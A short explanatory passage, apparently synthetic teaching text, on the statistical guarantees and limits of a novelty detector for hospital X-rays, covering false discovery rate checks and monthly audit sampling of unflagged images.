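The limits support using the detector as a main safeguard against images from another type of scanner. For children, checking the patient's age would be more reliable than the detector. The limit for the rare disease is 88%, so the hospital cannot rely on the detector to find it and would need another safeguard, such as a radiologist reading every X-ray.

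The condition about 12 days out of 60 follows from the FDR limit. A day on which every alarm is false has a false discovery proportion of 100%, so if the average is at most 10%, such days can make up at most 10% of days. If days are independent and the claim is true, the probability of 12 or more such days in 60 is at most about 1.5%. This check requires radiologists to decide whether each flagged X-ray is really novel.

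Each month, the hospital inspects only 300 of the roughly 6,000 X-rays it tests, looking for novel ones that raised no alarm. If it finds none, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged X-rays are novel, which could still be almost 60 a month.
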